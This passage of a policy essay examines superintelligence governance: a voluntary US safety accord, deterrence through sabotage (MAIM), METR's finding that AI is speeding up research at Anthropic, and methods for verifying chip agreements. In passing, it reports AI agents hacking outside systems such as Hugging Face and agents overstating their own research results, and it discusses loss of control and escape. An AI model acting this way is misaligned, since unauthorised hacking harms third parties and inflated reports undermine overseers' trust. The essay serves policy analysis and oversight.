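| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
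| External auditor | Let an independent assessor examine the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other three layers | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

All of this is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The task force has taken a firmer tone. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told the companies in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

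News from the day of the signing shows why self-policing is risky. The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The fourth layer could help with this failure, since the safety team would report to directors as well as to executives. But the directors would have to be willing to overrule the executives. Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they assess also applies to these auditors. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

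### Sacks's case for acting without an agreement

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and still an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied. Basu quotes his statement that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two weeks earlier, he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted companies to be disciplined by product liability, the threat of being sued for harm, rather than by government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

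A company that believes its next model is dangerous can hold it back today without the consent of Congress, its competitors or China, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run. This is a serious argument against waiting for an international agreement.

But Sacks also said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". If he is right, a company that holds back alone for long loses valuable time, and a government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to discourage it from holding back. An agreement is meant to solve this problem, which voluntary restraint leaves in place.

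Liability has a different limit, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but a $1.4 trillion company can expect to lose at most $14 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it about a seventh of the incentive it should have. Liability also couldn't be enforced if a superintelligence killed everyone.

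### Early access to new models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Companies are supposed to submit these models for assessment 30 days before release, according to Semafor. Sacks stressed that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime (post quoted in NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). OpenAI published a more ambitious plan the same week as the order, which would have turned recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

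In practice the government has also used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let the company restore them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants any such power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

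The episode is good evidence that a national government can act, whereas no existing international body could have taken two frontier models off the market. It is also a reason for caution, because outsiders do not know what would make the government do it again. Officials met the main AI companies in August to settle a new voluntary framework but kept the details private, which made smaller laboratories unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A Semafor columnist suspects that the government is hiding very little, since methods for evaluating these models are still primitive. If so, the government can block a model without a reliable way to tell whether it is dangerous.

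### Export controls as rules for other countries

Although the US rejects a global regulator, its export controls apply far beyond its borders. It requires licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. A Taiwanese manufacturer therefore needs American permission for some sales to Chinese customers. Chinese laboratories got around these rules by using data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the rules expanded to cover chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

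These controls can change with each administration. President Biden's "diffusion framework" sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, told an audience in New Delhi that the framework had put partners such as India in a "supposed second tier", and that Trump had repealed it (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). India had no vote on either decision. Without a treaty, most countries are still subject to foreign rules about AI, which the United States writes alone and designs mainly to protect its own lead.

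### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A government that controls AI projects at home still needs a way to respond when a rival's project looks dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper predicts that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. If every government knows this, none gains by seeking such dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

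Sabotage could range from covert interference to open military force. The threat of sabotage is meant to stop bids for dominance while leaving states free to develop and use AI at a similar pace. It can work only if governments know what counts as a bid, detect one in time, and can stop it without starting a war they fear more than the bid itself.

A simple example shows how these conditions interact. Country A is considering a secret bid for dominance, which would use 10 units of its resources and have a 50% chance of success if nobody interfered. If the bid succeeds, A gains 100 and its rival, B, loses 100. If B notices the bid, it can use 5 units to attempt sabotage, which has an 80% chance of stopping a bid that would otherwise have succeeded. Sabotage also carries a 10% risk of a war in which each country would lose 200.

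B's threat of sabotage is credible because B is better off carrying it out than doing nothing. Sabotage reduces B's expected loss by 40, from 50 to 10, and adds losses of only 25 (5 directly and 20 in expected war damage). A expects to gain 40 if B misses its bid and to lose 20 if B notices it, so A is deterred if it thinks the chance of being noticed is above two-thirds. The table changes one assumption at a time.

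| Change | B's saving from sabotage | B's cost | Would B act? | Chance of detection that deters A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | Yes | Above 67% |
| Sabotage works only 60% of the time | 30 | 25 | Yes | Above 80% |
| B is only 50% sure that the project is a bid | 20 | 25 | No | None |
| The risk of war is 20% | 40 | 45 | No | None |
| The risk of war is 5% | 40 | 15 | Yes | Above 80% |

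The last two rows show how the risk of war complicates deterrence. If war is too likely, B will not carry out its threat, so A has nothing to fear. If war is very unlikely, B's threat is more believable, but A has less to lose, so B needs better intelligence to deter A.

### Would governments see a bid, and recognise it?

Critics have challenged each of the conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms can also make a project much more capable without new construction.

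Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to rely on espionage at first and to develop more orderly ways of monitoring each other later. Espionage may be enough while hundreds of engineers know what a company is doing, but it would be less reliable once AI did most of the work. Orderly monitoring would help more, but it would require much of the international agreement that MAIM's supporters hoped to avoid.

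Deciding what should trigger sabotage may be a bigger problem. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists unclear red lines among the objections raised by researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A bid for dominance could look like ordinary commercial research, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The most obvious warning sign is AI taking over the research needed to improve AI, but companies are approaching that point gradually. China could already argue that American companies have passed it, citing what Amodei says about AI helping to build its successors. It could also quote the UN speech in which, according to Stan, Trump claimed a large lead over China. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how great powers behave, the American policy of staying as far ahead as possible encourages sabotage.

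### Would sabotage work without a war?

Sabotage also becomes less useful as projects become better protected. If frontier projects could resist cyberattacks and other covert interference, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. In the example, this would raise the risk of war, and B's threat could turn into a bluff.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deliberately leave their AI projects open to disruption, and perhaps give rivals shared control of an off switch. This could work in principle, because a government can protect a model from thieves while still allowing others to stop its training. But the government would have to accept a weakness that criminals or a third country might exploit, and trust that its rival had done the same.

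Critics also doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation comes only after an attack, but under MAIM a country would strike first, possibly at a harmless project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND discussed the analogy soon after the strategy appeared, in the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

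The best reply comes from Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten a rival's project whether or not anyone had a theory about it. They add that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a workable system of deterrence. If they are right, the danger of sabotage exists with or without MAIM, so it is not an objection to MAIM. Stabilising measures, such as telling rivals in advance which steps would follow which provocation, would still be worth having. But this reply defends MAIM as a way to manage a bad situation, and does not show that the situation would be stable enough to make a treaty unnecessary.

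### Deterrence with shared control of chips

A 2026 proposal would combine deterrence with shared control of computing power. An international organisation would gather most of the chips used for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. At first it would make decisions somewhat like the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries in the 1950s pooled control of two industries essential for war.

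The organisation could stop a dangerous project by cutting off its access to chips and models. Member states could also stop one themselves, normally through collective off switches and in extreme cases by intervening alone. The member states' power is meant to protect them if the organisation itself tried to dominate the world. France, Britain and the European Union, or other willing countries, could found the organisation and then press the leading states to join, partly by announcing in advance what might make them intervene.

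Members would be watching the same few sites, so they would have a better chance of noticing a bid than under ordinary MAIM, and they could stop it without attacking anyone. The design also addresses a gap in ordinary MAIM, which might keep two countries' AI equally capable but would not stop them from racing to use it in factories and armies.

It has the same weakness as the joint project. The US and China would have to hand over most of their best chips, and a request from France seems unlikely to persuade them. The plan to make the announced thresholds somewhat ambiguous also conflicts with the need for a clear trigger. And the more countries can stop a project, the more often one of them will do so by mistake. If ten members each had a 2% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 18%. A mistaken intervention by one country could start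 a war, whereas mistakenly using an off switch might waste a few weeks.

### Losing control at home

National control at least addresses loss of control directly. The first layer of the accord covers models' alignment and unauthorised hacking, and a company's staff have far better access to its systems than any foreign inspector. But in July OpenAI was slow to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. The order against Anthropic shows that officials can improvise such authority from export law. But they could not count on having 19 days to resolve the problem if a superintelligence were escaping, and nothing obliges them to warn other countries.

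Deterrence addresses loss of control only indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid endangers every other state, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project even if they do not fear being dominated. Suppose that A's bid in the example also has a 20% chance of ending in loss of control, which would cost each country 200. The expected cost to A is 40, which cancels its whole gain even if B never notices the bid. If A's government believed this, it would not need to be deterred. But if it put the chance at 2%, it would still expect to gain 36, and the threat from B might be the only thing holding it back.

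Threats work by changing decisions, so they can't deter a government from losing control of its AI by accident. A government that hasn't noticed what its own AI is doing will not stop because a rival might punish it, and the rival would have to discover the problem before the people running the project did. Deterrence may even make accidents worse. A government that reports a near miss gives its rival evidence that the project is dangerous and perhaps a pretext for sabotage, so it would have a strong reason to keep quiet, even if the two countries had set up a hotline for such reports.

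## How quickly superintelligence would follow AGI

Early preparation is most urgent if superintelligence follows AGI quickly. The main reason to expect that is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI. The case for it used to be almost entirely theoretical, but in 2026 outside investigators studied how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company.

### Good's argument

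In a 1965 article, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

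A machine could start this process of self-improvement once it matched the people who now design AI, which an AGI would do almost by definition. It wouldn't have to surpass everyone. But Good's argument doesn't show that the process would speed up. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and if the difficulty grew faster than the designers' ability, progress would slow even as the designers improved.

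### A model of the feedback loop

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by the useful work it gets from a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so monthly research effort is proportional to *S*. Let *E* be the total research effort so far, and let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles. Then *S* is proportional to *E* raised to the power *r*.

Doubling *S* requires multiplying *E* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

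| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | Five doublings (32 times better) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 59 months | 27 years |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. If *r* is 2, the number hardly matters, because the last five doublings take only three months. If *r* is 0.7, it determines whether superintelligence takes five years or a generation. Taken literally, the model with *r* at 2 also predicts infinitely good software after 20.5 months. That is impossible because a fixed stock of chips limits what software can do, so *r* must eventually fall, though this could happen before or after AI reaches superintelligence.

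Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how much effort went into a field with how much its software improved. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Five doublings would take 49 years if *r* were 0.4 and 14 months if it were 3.6. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

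### Chips, data and waiting for results

The model includes only researchers' labour, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, doubling the researchers' output would then speed up progress by only 46%. With this change to the model, progress accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. With *r* at 1.2, five doublings would take 46 months instead of 24. Better software would offset some of this slowdown, because it also reduces the computing power that experiments need.

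Data is another limit. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, but much research gives no clear answer for months. Some new training methods may also work only at larger scales, so even very clever researchers might need bigger training runs to benefit from them.

Physical tests take time too. Without trials and prototypes, AI might not learn enough about medicine or engineering to count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's broad sense, even if it was already superhuman at programming and mathematics. Its programming ability would still give governments reason to worry about cyberattacks.

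### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and internal use of AI. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself.

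According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about, for example, how difficulty varies between tasks.

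When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models,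 which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

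### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimating *r* would require roughly those figures. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since knowing what works best would help any competitor, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

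METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, so it has no financial stake in the answer. But one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Karpf had warned in September that companies might hire the people who assess them. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock offering ever. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, so the company's interests did not all favour a low estimate.

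### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, and that growth has not accelerated. For overall progress to double, software must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. If computing power and labour matter equally in research, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner.

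In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and agreement between a rough model and a poll of employees does not prove much. The calculation can also support a less dramatic conclusion, because if making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, other inputs hold research back a great deal.

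Tadepalli doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out growth in training compute as an explanation, but experimental compute is a separate input. Under Greenblatt's equation, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain when labour and experimental compute grow in proportion. Applying that to METR's 80% gives 44%, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's share was below half. If so, the acceleration depends more on buying chips than METR's estimate implies, and limits on research compute would slow it more.

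### Anthropic's threshold

According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as dramatic when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

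In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

A threshold that a company can cross on expectation alone is a sensible early warning because it leaves some time to respond, but outsiders cannot verify an expectation. The company's public position also went from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, much less time than a legislature would normally need to react.

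### Weak results on open-ended research

AI has had much less impressive results on tests that give it a research problem to solve alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

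The comparison was demanding because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked well enough to be published, and most human research projects do not produce anything that good. A typical human team given the same assignment might also have fallen short. The experiment used only one human method, and leading companies can spend far more on each idea than the experiment did.

For a July 2026 paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other scientists had already studied but whose findings were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. However, the test covered only two questions, and the judges were assessing work on questions of their own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, argues that benchmarks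 are misleading because they cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

Newer models have the same trouble with ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office in November. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

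### Fast help and poor independence

These results are compatible with METR's because METR measured what people and AI achieved together, mostly on tasks with clear answers, whereas Epoch AI and Kirgis's team measured what AI could do alone, without being told what a good answer would look like. An agent that can run a hundred experiments overnight is very useful to a researcher who can choose the right ones.

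But the weak results are better evidence of when AGI will arrive than of how quickly superintelligence would follow. A system that cannot do open-ended research is not yet an AGI, because people can do such research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on each project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. Research then goes ten times as fast. If AI learns to do half of what is left, research goes twenty times as fast. If AI learns the rest, people no longer limit the speed, though computing power still does. The last skills that AI lacks might therefore delay AGI for years, but superintelligence might follow very soon after AI learns them, because everything else would already be automated. The human bottleneck that Narayanan relies on for control could then disappear suddenly.

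Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

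METR's findings made him think the first step is much stronger than he had believed. On the second step, the doubling at Anthropic is evidence against some economists' prediction that a shortage of compute would cancel out any increase in labour, but a shortage could still appear later. He thinks the third step is only a little stronger than he had believed. He concludes that it "could go either way", but adds that even without a continuing acceleration, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress would take three to five years.

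This seems a fair reading of the evidence. METR's figures make a gap of several decades less plausible, but they do not show that *r* is above 1, because an acceleration that comes partly from hiring, new methods and more chips might not continue when AI works alone.

### Forecasts since November

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%.

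They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Such a system would exceed most definitions of AGI and be close to superintelligence. They think the whole transition could take less than a year.

Their simpler methods extend recent trends and date the superhuman researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. But several of these methods rely on the same data from Anthropic, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In August, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they now infer, which is a good reason to be cautious about its new predictions too.

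Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt was also surprised by the acceleration, having expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Legg forecasts a much slower three to six years between Minimal AGI and full AGI, partly because he starts counting earlier, from a system that might still be unable to do original AI research.

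### What each gap would leave time for

The table shows what governments could still do after AGI arrived, depending on the gap.

| Gap | What governments could still do | What they would need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Use powers they already had, such as stopping a training run | Laws in force, evaluators inside the companies, and agreed ways to stop and check each other |
| Three years | Pass national laws and add a protocol to an existing convention | The convention, draft limits and tested methods of measurement |
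| Ten years | Negotiate some treaties from the beginning | An understanding that the leader will not use its position to dominate the others |

Preparing for a short gap between AGI and superintelligence would waste some diplomats' and engineers' time if the gap turned out to be long, but that is a small loss compared with an irreversible mistake. Strict limits imposed now would do much more harm than preparation if the forecast of a short gap were wrong.

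AGI is also the wrong trigger for rules on superintelligence. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up the research that leads to superintelligence, even though there is no agreement that AGI exists. A rule that took effect when research reached a certain speed would match the danger more closely. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* supports targeted policy on automated AI research, whatever that research leads to, because automation changes how the field works.

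### Measurements that would show a short gap

The most direct sign that *r* was high enough for the loop to sustain itself would be that successive improvements of the same size took less and less time while the supply of chips grew no faster than before. Companies could also run the experiments that Ho and Whitfill want. For example, they could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and AI assistance and compare their progress. If teams with much more assistance but no extra chips soon stopped gaining, a long gap would be more likely.

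Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Repeating these ratings over time would show which tasks still depended on people. A rapid rise in the scores for choosing problems and judging results would be more worrying than another gain in programming. Epoch AI could also repeat its test of invention with new methods that no model had seen. A result near 100% on several methods would be much stronger evidence of invention than 15% on one.

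Benchmarks alone will become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, models increasingly score too near the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

Outsiders also see results late. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. If the gap between these dates shrank from months to weeks, the public might learn of one model only after the company had begun using the next. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Officials could then read the redacted figures in confidence, which would largely address the company's objection that publishing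 them would help its competitors.

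## Whether an international agreement could be verified

Neither the US nor China is likely to stop or slow AI development unless it can check that the other has done the same. Inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what they are being used for, how large each training run is, and whether banned research continues.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the fullest survey of ways to verify an agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They conclude that verification is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon, provided those governments want it badly enough. Most of the methods still needed years of development, but greater access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector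 who is allowed to read a company's code does not need a special chip to find out what the code does.

The table gives their estimates of how long each method would take to develop.

| What inspectors need to know | Ready within about a year | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Registers of owners and locations; visits to count chips; satellite images | Jointly guarded entrances (up to 2 years); chips that report their location (2 to 4 years) |
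| What the chips are doing | Switching them off; limits on connections between groups of chips | Power signatures (up to 2 years); monitoring devices beside or inside chips (2 to 5 years) |
| How large a training run is | Records of each run; accounts of chip time | Repeating parts of a declared run (1 to 5 years) |
| Whether banned research continues | Interviews; whistleblower programmes; keeping track of key experts | Automatic screening of how people use AI models (1 to 2 years) |

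These estimates are two years old, but the slower methods are still unfinished. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds open problems in every part of the task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

### Where the chips are

New chips would be relatively easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and those plants depend on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Officials could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

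The chips already in use are much harder to track, because nobody has kept a register of them. Countries would have to declare their data centres. Inspectors would then visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located only about 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

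Even if inspectors found 99% of the chips, about 200,000 would be missing. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, someone who could pool them all would need less than four hours to complete the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty allows.

Searching for data centres would help only with large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling found on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. This evidence comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than look for data centres, partly because developers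 are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from several servers in known places, and the delay of each reply would limit how far away the chip could be. For example, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds cannot have come from more than 300 km away, since nothing travels faster than light. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key so that no other device could answer for it. Current chips probably do not protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

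Governments can try these methods before there is a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests on-site and remote video inspections to check that exported American chips are where their buyers say they are. These inspections would support existing export controls and expose problems with the methods before a larger agreement depended on them.

### What the chips are doing

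Switching chips off is the surest way to prevent training, and inspectors can easily confirm it. But most governments would want to keep using chips for inference, which means running existing models. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so they are hard to tell apart from outside.

Training needs far more communication between chips than running a trained model does, and one promising method uses this difference. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group serving 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would need to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters together with other groups, it might have to exchange 200 gigabytes after each update. If its outside connection were limited to 0.4 megabytes a second, a single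 update would take almost six days, and training requires many thousands of updates.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in under a year with existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The limits would also block some harmless uses, such as generating video, and would become less reliable if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

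Inspectors could instead learn the pattern of power use and network traffic that permitted work produces. They would read the code once, record the pattern while it ran, and later check only that the pattern stayed the same. The company would reveal its secrets briefly rather than continuously, but it would have to let the inspectors back in whenever it changed its models substantially.

A more ambitious plan is to seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it. The chip would destroy itself if someone tried to open the box. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version for existing chips would take one or two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. Each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a weakness in the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid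 that problem by recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would have raw evidence of what the chips had done, but would still need a way to tell whether the agreement allowed it.

### How large a training run is

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is easier to picture as time on a particular number of chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 1,000 chips need

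10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

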